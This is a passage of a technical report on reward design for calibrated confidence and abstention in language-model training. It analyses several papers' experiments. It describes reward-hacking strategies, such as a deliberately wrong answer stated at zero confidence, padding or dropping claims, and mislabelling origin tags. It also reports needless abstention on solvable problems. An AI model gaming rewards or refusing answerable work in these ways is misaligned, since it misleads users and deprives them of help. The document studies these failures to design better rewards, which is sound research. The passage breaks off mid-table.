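A model that honestly reports c = q receives an average reward of q², and misreporting lowers that average by (c − q)². Since q² rises with q, the model also maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that both incentives hold. Their experiments fit the theory on the training task, where calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness.

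Under this reward, a model that misjudges its chances of being right loses little. If it states 0.8 when it is right 60% of the time, it scores 0.32 on average, compared with 0.36 if it had stated 0.6. In the earlier example with a penalty of 3, the same misjudgment lowered the score from 0 to −0.6. The small difference makes the training signal weak, because chance changes the reward for a single reply by far more than 0.04. The proof establishes which policy scores best, but not that training will find it.

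*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's reward, correctness minus the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) generalizes it, using one function of the confidence c for right answers and another for wrong ones. In RLCR, these functions are 2c − c² and −c², respectively.

### Why calibration can't be the whole reward

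If a trainer drops the correctness term and rewards only −(c − y)², a model that honestly states its probability q of being correct receives −q(1 − q) on average. That is −0.24 for a model that is 60% sure and −0.0475 for one that is 95% sure. A model can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "the 32nd of March", and stating a confidence of 0. The answer is useless to the user, but it gets the maximum reward of 0 because the stated confidence is perfectly calibrated.

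Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may learn this trick. They classify two earlier methods as rewarding calibration alone. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which is based on the logarithmic scoring rule. Their objection is that such a reward permits the trick, but a model would still have to come across it in training before the reward could reinforce it.

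Adding a reward for correctness helps only if the reward is large enough. With a weight λ on correctness, the honest reporter's expected reward is λq − q(1 − q). If λ is 0.5, this is negative for every q between 0 and 0.5, so the deliberately wrong answer still scores higher on hard questions. It no longer does at λ = 1, the weight RLCR uses.

The general condition comes from asking what happens when the model finds a slightly better answer. Write S(c, 1) for the confidence penalty on a right answer and S(c, 0) for the penalty on a wrong one. When q rises a little, a few wrong answers become right ones. Each gains λ and swaps a penalty of S(q, 0) for one of S(q, 1). The model will also adjust its stated confidence, but that has no first-order effect because c was already at its best value. A better answer therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as

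S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) ≤ λ for every q.

For the Brier score the left side is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1. (The printed proof by Damani and colleagues has slips in its signs, but this condition is right.)

The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also proper. The left side of the condition is then ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. With λ = 1, a model that is less than about 65% sure of its best answer would do better by giving a deliberately wrong one at zero confidence. With λ = 5, this happens only when q is below about 2%. A trainer can therefore use a large weight and accept the remaining problem, or remove it by capping the penalty. If stated confidence must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, a weight of 4.6 is enough.

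### The same reward from thresholds

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that RLCR and the open rubric are closely related, though they look quite different.

A user with confidence threshold t sees the model's answer only if its stated confidence c is at least t. Multiplied by 1 − t, the open rubric's rewards are 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The score for this user is therefore y − t if c ≥ t and 0 otherwise, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

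Now add up the scores over users with every threshold from 0 to 1. Only those with thresholds up to c see the answer, so the total is

∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2.

Doubling this gives 2cy − c². Since y is either 0 or 1, y² = y, so 2cy − c² equals y − (c − y)², the RLCR reward.

If the model states a confidence of 0.7 and is right, every user with a threshold t up to 0.7 gains 1 − t. These gains add up to 0.455, and doubling them gives 0.91, which matches the RLCR formula's 1 − 0.3². If the answer is wrong, the users' losses add up to 0.245, and doubling them gives a reward of −0.49.

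The five-outcome scheme was a sum of two such bets, with thresholds of 0.22 and 0.86 in the worked example. RLCR spreads the bets evenly over all thresholds. Its weight on correctness is large enough to avoid favouring a deliberate error, because a right answer scores higher than a wrong one in every bet and therefore in any sum of them.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had already derived the link slightly differently in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They give 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, then average over the threshold t. Their rewards are twice as far apart, so they get 2cy − c² without the doubling.

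They also show that giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a logarithmic type of score, which they cut off just short of the two ends to keep it finite. Choosing a scoring rule therefore amounts to deciding which users matter most. Suppose a model states 0.99 when its true chance is 0.9. Under the Brier score, this adds 0.0081 to the expected penalty, exactly as much as stating 0.59 when the true chance is 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, the added penalty for the first mistake is nearly nine times as large as for the second. RLCR barely penalizes the first mistake, even though it is the one that harms someone who acts only on answers that are at least 95% certain.

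### Partly right answers, several claims and marks of origin

The analysis so far assumes that y is 0 or 1, but a reconstructed letter is more likely to be partly faithful, and a grader might score its fidelity at, say, 0.5. With fractional scores, the RLCR formula gives an honest reporter an expected reward equal to the average fidelity minus its variance, so the model gains by being predictable. A bland letter that is certain to be half right earns 0.5. An attempt with a 70% chance of being completely right and a 30% chance of being worthless earns 0.49 on average, although its average fidelity is higher. The formula derived from the thresholds, 2cy − c², doesn't have this bias. It gives the bland letter 0.25 and the riskier attempt 0.49. The two formulas are the same only when y is 0 or 1, so a trainer who grades fidelity on a scale has to choose between them.

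With a single number for the whole letter, the woman also couldn't judge the line she cares about, the one about the boat. Scoring each claim separately would help, but the trainer must then decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a letter makes three claims with chances of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 of being true, all honestly stated. Under RLCR, their expected rewards are about 0.90, 0.81 and 0.09. If the trainer averages the scores, the letter gets 0.60, and deleting the doubtful claim raises that to 0.86. The model then has a reason to leave out the kind of guess that marking was supposed to permit. If the trainer adds the scores, the model has a reason to keep the doubtful claim, but also to pad the letter with safe claims, each of which adds nearly a full point.

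Wu and colleagues ran into further difficulties when they tried to mark individual claims. Replacing a doubtful step in a mathematical solution with "I don't know" often left the rest incoherent, so they kept the step and highlighted it. Correctness was also hard to define for steps in the model's private reasoning, since a step that correctly points out an earlier mistake is itself right but may be a sign that the whole solution is unreliable. They therefore assessed only the steps of the final solution. Because they had no labels for individual steps, they had to train on whether the final answer was right.

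The algebra does not cover origin tags, which mark where each line came from. Suppose the aunt went to chapel most Sundays, and the model adds a line about chapel with a stated confidence of 0.8. If such lines are right 80% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated and RLCR has nothing to correct. The woman may still assume that the line came from her notes. A grader could score the tags separately, but no theorem establishes how large the penalty for a false tag should be relative to the penalty for a badly judged probability.

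A mark that carries no penalty causes a problem here too. If the grader penalizes only false "[notes]" tags, the safest policy is to label every sentence "[invented]", including the one about the boat. The grader also has to penalize "[invented]" when the sentence is in the notes.

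## Experiments: training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers

Most training experiments so far have left out marked approximations. The model either answers or says "I don't know", and each outcome has a fixed reward. This simple setup lets researchers compare a trained model with the theory on questions with checkable answers.

### What ordinary correctness rewards do to abstention

The usual alternative is to reward only correct answers. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report in *Abstain-R1* that when a question omits something needed to solve it, models tuned by reinforcement learning may invent the missing condition and answer with high confidence. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) called this side effect a "hallucination tax" in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

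Liang and colleagues found much the same with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. Training without any unanswerable questions lowered its refusal rate on a set of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 4.4%, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 67.5%. Anyone who measured only accuracy would have seen a clear improvement.

### TruthRL and a penalty of 1

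*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper compared this ternary reward with a binary one that also gave −1 for abstentions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents. R-Tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning that uses "I don't know" as the example answer to any question the model failed in all of 256 attempts.

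| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward cut wrong answers by more than half, or 20.1 percentage points, and correct answers by 3.7 points. If the two models are otherwise alike, only about one in six of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer. With a penalty of 1, abstaining scores better than answering on average when the answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct, so most of those abstentions were worthwhile.

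Retrieval explains some of the improvement over the untrained model. Without documents, the ternary reward cut wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. Training can teach a model to use documents better, but it is unlikely to add many facts the model never learned.

Wei and colleagues explain the difference between the two rewards with a group of two replies, one an abstention and the other wrong. Under the binary reward both score −1, which is also the group average, so GRPO favours neither. Under the ternary reward the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1, for an average of −0.5. Subtracting this average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5, gives an adjustment of +1 for the abstention and −1 for the wrong answer.

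Correct replies raise the group's average reward, so with a penalty of 1 for wrong replies, GRPO reinforces abstaining only when a group has more wrong replies than correct ones.

Wei and colleagues found that, during training with the ternary reward, abstention rose steadily in groups with abstentions and wrong answers but no correct reply, and fell in groups with at least one correct reply. They call the latter "anti-abstention" groups, which is slightly too broad, since a group with one correct reply and five wrong ones still reinforces abstention. Abstention fell across the "anti-abstention" groups as a whole, which suggests that groups with so few correct replies were in the minority.

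### How well the learned caution transfers

The same model, trained only on CRAG, was also tested on other datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its correct answers rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of these problems, although the untrained model could solve most of them. What it had learned about when to abstain was of little use outside factual questions.

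MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, was harder. With retrieval, the ternary model got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong, and abstained on the rest. It gave far fewer wrong answers than the binary model, which got 26.1% right and 73.7% wrong. But just under half of the ternary model's answers were right, so under a penalty of 1 it scores −0.9 per hundred questions, slightly less than a model that always abstains. Someone who can easily check answers might prefer the binary model because it got more questions right.

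### Is zero the right reward for abstaining?

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, keeping 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. By the earlier formula, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
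| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance, but they measure balance as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the reward they used to train the middle model. If the final score also gives half a point for an abstention, the model in the bottom row scores higher, at about 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment is better evidence that the reward for abstaining controls how often a model abstains than that zero is the right value.

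Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the fixed list of unknown questions, since what the model can answer changes as it learns. *TIAR* (2026) reweights abstention by the model's success rate. Ordinary GRPO already does something similar, because each new group of replies gives a rough estimate of the model's current chance of being right.

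### Separate models for separate penalties

If the penalty controls caution as the algebra predicts, raising it should first make a model withhold the answers it is least certain of. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. One experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

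The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported results. Increasing the penalty from 5 to 10 raises the threshold for answering from 83% to 91%, so the additional abstentions should be on questions the model has an 83–91% chance of answering correctly. Roughly 83–91% of these abstentions should therefore replace correct answers.

| Penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Extra abstentions replacing correct answers | Predicted |
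|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – | – |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 14% | 0–50% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 90% | 50–67% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 83% | 67–83% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 88% | 83–91% |

Three of the four steps fit. The exception is the step from 1 to 2, where abstentions rise by only two percentage points, so small differences between training runs could account for it. The calculation is rough because each row is a different model, and the extra abstentions may not all be on questions the previous model answered. Mohamadi and colleagues also chose when to stop each run using the same 2,538 problems on which they report results, which could make the results look slightly better than they are.

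A penalty of 1 nearly halves wrong answers and lowers correct ones by less than a point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removes another 2.5 points of wrong answers but loses 19 points of correct ones. That tradeoff is reasonable only if a wrong answer is about ten times as bad as a correct answer is good.

#### Does every level of risk need its own model?

Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model under every penalty and argue that no single model can replace the whole family. The results at the two extremes support this. Under a penalty of 10, the model trained without a penalty averages −0.20 points per question, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.39. When both are scored without a penalty, the first averages 0.89 and the second 0.64.

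The case for separate models is weaker at the penalties in between. Only three of the five models had the highest score under the penalty used to train them. The model trained with a penalty of 1 was best under penalties of 1 and 2, came within about 0.013 points of the best under 0 and 5, and fell clearly behind only at 10. On these problems, a developer could use one moderately cautious model for most purposes and train another for cases where mistakes are very serious.

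Their claim also concerns models trained with a fixed penalty. A single model that adapts to a penalty stated in its prompt could in principle replace all five, but the one they tried to train responded only weakly to the stated penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the separate models by sending each problem to the most cautious one first and passing it to the next whenever a model abstained. This sequence solved 90.0% of the problems with an average of 1.58 attempts, close to the 91.1% they got by taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty. But the last model in the sequence almost never abstains, so wrong answers rose back to 10.0%. Leaving it out reduced wrong answers to 6.9% and correct ones to 88.5%.

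#### Comparison with stated confidence

A developer can also serve several thresholds with one model trained with RLCR, the reward based on the Brier score, by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is too low. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model on the same problems. At a penalty of 0 or 1, it performed about as well as the models trained separately for each penalty. At a penalty of 10, it got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the model trained with that penalty.

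In theory, the two methods should make the same decisions if the stated confidence is accurate, but many correct answers had a stated confidence below the 91% cut-off. This may be partly because RLCR gives little extra weight to accuracy near the top of the confidence scale. Still, RLCR required one training run rather than five, and it gives the user a confidence score even when the developer withholds no answers.

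### When a model abstains because the problem is long

Mohamadi and colleagues ran a second experiment on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Qwen3-1.7B had to work out who was who from what five to seven islanders said about each other. Trained without a penalty for wrong answers, it solved about 84% of the puzzles and got most of the rest wrong. Trained with a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%. It abstained on roughly 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones.

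At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training, but the rate then fell back to about 10%. It had evidently not lost the ability to solve them. At a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle and did not recover.

Unlike questions about birthdays, these puzzle prompts contain everything needed to find the answer, but the model may lack the skill or space to work it out. Mohamadi and colleagues limited each reply to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), deducted half the error penalty for an unfinished reply, and told the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't reach an answer in time. The untrained model ran out of space on about 90% of hard puzzles. In 59% of the 44 abstentions they examined, the stated reason was time or effort, and another 14% came after reasoning that had reached a logical impasse. "I don't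 know" could therefore mean that the model hadn't finished, in which case a second attempt may succeed.

Some abstentions were also needless by the reward's standard. The researchers list five puzzles that the unpenalized model usually solved but the model trained with a penalty of 10 often declined. On three of them, the unpenalized model was right at least 98% of the time, yet the penalized model abstained in about 70–80% of its attempts. On the other two, the unpenalized model was right about 86% and 88% of the time, which is below the 91% threshold, so the reward should produce abstention there. In a sixth case, a model trained with a penalty of only 1 abstained in 53% of its attempts at a puzzle, though the unpenalized model solved it 84% of the time.

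### The same reward has different effects on different models

The effect of a threshold depends on how likely the model is to be right, so the same reward can change one model's behavior slightly and another's drastically. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, which contains four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Correct answers earned 1, wrong answers earned −1, and the reward for abstaining varied. The table gives the rounded percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining replies.

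| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained at −0.5. With four options, the most likely one always has at least a 25% chance of being right, which is the threshold, so guessing scores at least as well on average as abstaining.

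The models' accuracy may also explain the difference at 0.3. When Granite had to answer every question, it was right 46.8% of the time, so answering everything would earn it slightly less than 0 on average. If it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it would do best to always abstain once abstaining earned 0 or more. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time, so answering everything would earn it 0.35, slightly more than the 0.3 for abstaining. A trainer who copies a reward from a study of a stronger model could therefore end up with a model that never answers. Measuring the model's accuracy before training would help predict this.

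A model can abstain more often without improving. After training with a reward of 0 for abstaining, Qwen got 27.0% of the questions wrong. The untrained model, offered the same "I don't know" option, got 27.3% wrong but answered nearly ten percentage points more of the questions correctly. The extra abstentions therefore seem to have replaced almost only correct answers. The exact size of that loss is uncertain because the test set had only about 100 questions, which gives a share near 50% a margin of error of about ten points either way. The large swings in Granite's behaviour are much harder to attribute to chance.

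### Teaching a model to abstain before rewarding it

GRPO can't reinforce abstention if the model never abstains in its sampled replies. Jha and colleagues ran into this problem with open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the MATH problems, so with eight replies per group, about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. Reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the model still never abstained.

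The next experiment was close to Schulman's two-stage proposal. The first stage fine-tuned the model on examples, with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the questions. The second stage applied the ternary reward, this time with −0.5 for abstaining. The resulting model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%.

Jha and colleagues present this as halving the errors while lowering accuracy by about ten points, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, which never abstained, the more cautious model gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the model that never abstained scores 32 per hundred questions and the more cautious one scores 9.

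Labelling questions "I don't know" at random can train the model to withhold what it knows, as Schulman had warned. Choosing the questions the model had got wrong did no better here. The model answered 21% of questions correctly and 34% incorrectly, and abstained on 44%. Jha and colleagues suspect that too many of the examples ended in "I don't know", and propose using a smaller share. *Abstain-R1* provides some support for the two-stage method, since examples greatly improved what its model said after refusing.

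### Rewarding a useful refusal

A bare "I don't know" doesn't tell the user why a question can't be answered. Liang and colleagues rewarded their 3-billion-parameter model for explaining what was missing. In one of their questions, the model must calculate x² + y but isn't given y, so a useful refusal would say that the value of y is needed.

The model was first fine-tuned on example refusals, then trained with GRPO on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an unanswerable question, a bare refusal earned 0.3 and a refusal with the right explanation earned 1. A small language model checked the explanation against a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal −1. Replies to both kinds of question earned an extra point for using the right format.

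| Reward for refusing an answerable question | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The penalty for unwarranted refusals worked roughly as intended. The model refused more than a third of the answerable questions without the penalty and about a fifth with the full penalty, which was close to its rate before training. However, with the full penalty it also identified fewer of the unanswerable questions.

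Suppose the model thinks a question has probability p of being answerable, and that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly if so. Answering earns 0.5p on average. Refusing with the right explanation earns (1 − p) − p, which is higher only if p is below 0.4. If unwarranted refusals carry no penalty, refusing earns 1 − p, which is higher if p is below 0.67. With the full penalty, a bare refusal is better than answering only if p is below about 0.17. The model therefore has a strong incentive to identify the flaw before refusing.

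Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning was important for the explanations. A model trained without it still refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave the right reason for only 8.5%. With five worked examples in its prompt, the untrained model refused 59.2% and gave the right reason for 44.4%. Much of the improvement over the untrained model without examples therefore came from making the desired behaviour clear, and reinforcement learning added a better balance between answerable and unanswerable questions.

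### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, used a similar reward for questions about dates and periods. For example, when asked who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967, GPT-4o gave a name, though the right reply is "No Answer". The reward was 1 for replying "No Answer" to an unanswerable question, and 0 for answering such a question or for replying "No Answer" to an answerable one.

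Answers to answerable questions earned one point for an exact match plus their ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A perfect answer therefore earned 2, but a wrong answer could also earn a partial reward. If the reference were "Pierre Fabre", the answer "Pierre Dupont" would share one of two words and earn 0.5.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on worked examples and trained with reinforcement learning matched the reference answer more often than GPT-4o, by 3.5 percentage points on the easier questions and 5.8 on the harder ones. Its detection rate for unanswerable questions was also 20% better than that of a version with fine-tuning alone. But Zhou and colleagues warn that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning carried a risk of overconfidence.

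The reward may contribute to that risk because it teaches a model to recognize questions that have no answer, which is different from recognizing that it doesn't know the answer. A question about a birthday the model has never seen still has an answer, so "No Answer" earns 0. A guessed date might be right and may earn partial credit even when it is wrong, so the best policy is to fabricate one. The *Abstain-R1* reward strengthens this incentive, since a wrong date earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1.

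A trainer who wants to discourage both kinds of fabrication would also need to penalize wrong answers to answerable questions more heavily than refusals.

### What these experiments leave untested

Most of these models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems probably have. The main exception is Llama 3.3 70B, which Wei and colleagues tested. On CRAG, the ternary reward cut its wrong answers from 26.4% to 17.3%, while correct answers barely changed, from 58.5% to 57.9%. So the method also works on a larger model, although that model had fewer errors to remove.

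Every task also has a short final answer that a grader can compare with a reference, which makes grading easier than it would be for a reconstructed letter. Even so, the choice of grader matters. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with simple matching rules, the trained model abstained on nearly everything.

In these experiments, a model could express doubt about an answer only by withholding it, which is their most important limitation for this report. At high thresholds, this suppresses many correct answers. In the mathematics experiment, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 led to about 21 more abstentions per hundred problems, about 19 of which replaced correct answers. A user might well have wanted to see those answers with a warning, but none of these rewards encourages the model to add one.

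## Experiments: models told a confidence target or asked to state their confidence

A model trained with a fixed penalty learns one level of caution. To let the user choose the level, a trainer can put a confidence target in the prompt and reward the model for answering only when its chance of being right is above the target. The model can also be trained to always answer and state the probability that its answer is right. This second method is closer to marking approximations, because the user still sees the doubtful answers.

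### Explicit Risk Thresholding

Wu and colleagues first tried Explicit Risk Thresholding, their name for a direct version of the open rubric. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and wrote t and the matching penalty into the prompt. They instructed the model to answer only if its confidence was above t, and used the stated penalty in the training reward.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. The model gave fewer wrong answers as training went on, but the stated confidence threshold made almost no difference to how often it abstained or got a problem wrong. It abstained too often even at a threshold of t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, so it often solved fewer problems than a model trained only on correctness.

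Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds make optimization too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy. Mohamadi and colleagues, who had seen only a weak response to the stated penalty in their own attempt, argued that a single model can't serve every level of risk. If they were right, open rubrics would be useful for testing models but not for training them.

### How GRPO can erase the penalty

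He and colleagues blame a step in the training algorithm instead. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. When a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them has no effect on the result of this division.

Suppose a fraction ρ of the replies earn the higher reward h and the rest earn the lower reward l. The average is l + ρ(h − l), so the better replies are (1 − ρ)(h − l) above it and the worse ones are ρ(h − l) below it. The standard deviation is (h − l)√(ρ(1 − ρ)). After the division, the adjustments are

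- √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the better replies;
- −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the worse ones.

The gap h − l no longer appears, so the penalty does not affect the adjustments. The table shows this for a group of eight replies with two abstentions and six wrong answers.

| Target t | Penalty L | Before division: abstention / wrong | After division: abstention / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
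| 0.9 | 9 | +6.75 / −2.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |

For example, in a group of two replies, one an abstention and one an answer, the division makes the answer's adjustment +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The average adjustment is 2q − 1, which is positive when q is above 0.5, so training pushes the model towards a 50% threshold even when the stated target is 90%. Without the division, the adjustment is +1/2 or −L/2, and its average is positive when q > L/(1 + L), which is the stated target.

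Groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions do keep some information about the confidence target, because the penalty affects whether an abstention scores above the group's average. But He and colleagues found that these groups were rare with eight replies per prompt and became rarer during training. Eventually, every reply in most groups received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal.

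#### Did the earlier experiment use GRPO?

This explanation seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' appendix, which gives Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) as their default algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses its predictions as the baseline. Because PPO doesn't divide by the spread of rewards within a group of replies to the same question, the derivation wouldn't apply to it.

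However, according to the caption for their Explicit Risk Thresholding results, they trained this model with GRPO, while PPO was the default for the paper's other variants. The explanation can therefore apply to the original failure, though that alone doesn't show it is correct.

The better evidence comes from experiments by He and colleagues. When they reproduced Explicit Risk Thresholding, the abstention rates for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 almost completely overlapped throughout training. Their own method separated the three curves, but restoring the division made them overlap too. That comparison changes only one step, so it is good evidence that the division is enough to stop the model from learning the target. Doubling the group size to 16 replies didn't fix the problem, although on mathematics it produced more groups with all three outcomes.

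Neither paper reports training Explicit Risk Thresholding with PPO. If that also failed, the division couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Keeping the penalty within bounds

Without the division, groups with high targets can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets), the method He and colleagues propose, multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b. For a given target, the multiplier is the same for every reply, so the threshold stays at t. The exponent b controls how much the rewards shrink at high targets.

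| b | t = 0.1: correct / wrong | t = 0.9: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / −0.11 | 1 / −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 / −0.11 | 0.32 / −2.85 |
| 1 | 0.9 / −0.1 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the confidence targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b at 0.5, it took about 400 training steps to distinguish them clearly, and with b at 1 it never did. RLEC therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties differ widely at first and the updates become more stable later.

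The failure at b = 1 complicates the explanation, because that run also had no division and its reward favours the right threshold in theory. Part of the reason may be that a correct answer in that run scores exactly 1 point more than a wrong one at every target. A group with only correct and wrong answers gives the same adjustments whether the target is 0.1 or 0.9, so the model can learn about the target only from groups that include an abstention. In those groups, a wrong answer at the 0.9 target loses 0.9 points instead of 9. Removing the division seems necessary with GRPO, but the differences between targets also have to be large enough to affect training. Wu and colleagues may have been partly right that optimization was the problem.

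The steadily rising schedule for b isn't clearly the best choice. The model trained with b fixed at 0.5 did slightly better on the overall measures of calibration, but it solved 15.6% of AIME problems when it had to answer, compared with 19.8% for the model trained with the schedule. He and colleagues preferred the schedule because they didn't want calibration to reduce the model's ability to answer. They ran each setting only once, so these small differences could be due to chance.

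### What changing the target does

He and colleagues trained on 30,000 examples. Half were mathematics problems, and half were questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. The prompt gave the confidence target but not the points, so it was simpler than a full open rubric.

They then tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge. For Qwen3-4B-Base, raising the confidence target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% and correct ones from 55% to 41%. Nearly half of the extra abstentions therefore replaced correct answers. This can be appropriate, because a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly should answer at the lower target and abstain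 at the higher one.

However, 81% is below the prompt's 90% target, so a user willing to accept one error in ten answers would get almost two. A model that followed the rule exactly would answer only when its chance of being correct was above 90%, so its accuracy would also be above 90%.

Control was finer on two years of AIME problems, where He and colleagues varied the confidence target in steps of 0.01 and drew 1,024 samples at each target. Abstention rose fairly smoothly with the target, and accuracy generally met or exceeded it. At low targets, abstaining removed mainly wrong answers. The pattern continued up to 0.95, although the training targets had stopped at 0.9.

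Abstention also changed sensibly when the model could reason for longer. Raising the larger 30-billion-parameter model's limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens increased its AIME accuracy from 27% to 39% when it had to answer. With the higher limit, it also abstained less on the mathematics validation set at the 0.9 target.

On factual recall, by contrast, a higher confidence target barely improved the accuracy of the answers the 30-billion-parameter model gave. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short questions about obscure facts, the model was right 8.3% of the time when it had to answer. He and colleagues calculate how far accuracy on answered questions falls below each of ten targets from 0 to 0.9, then average the shortfalls. The model's average shortfall was 0.368, compared with about 0.375 for a model that answered every question with 8.3% accuracy.

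It abstained more often than the model trained only on correctness, which reduced its wrong answers, but the abstentions seem to have removed right answers in similar proportion. The training questions came either with paragraphs or with everything needed to work out the answer, so the model had little opportunity to learn which facts it could recall.

### The target against a stated probability

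He and colleagues also trained models with RLCR, the reward that subtracts the squared confidence error from correctness. To compare the methods, they kept an RLCR answer if its stated confidence was at least t and counted it as an abstention otherwise. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, and the table shows the average score over the ten targets. All results pool the questions from the eight benchmarks.

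| Model and training | Accuracy when answering everything | Average shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
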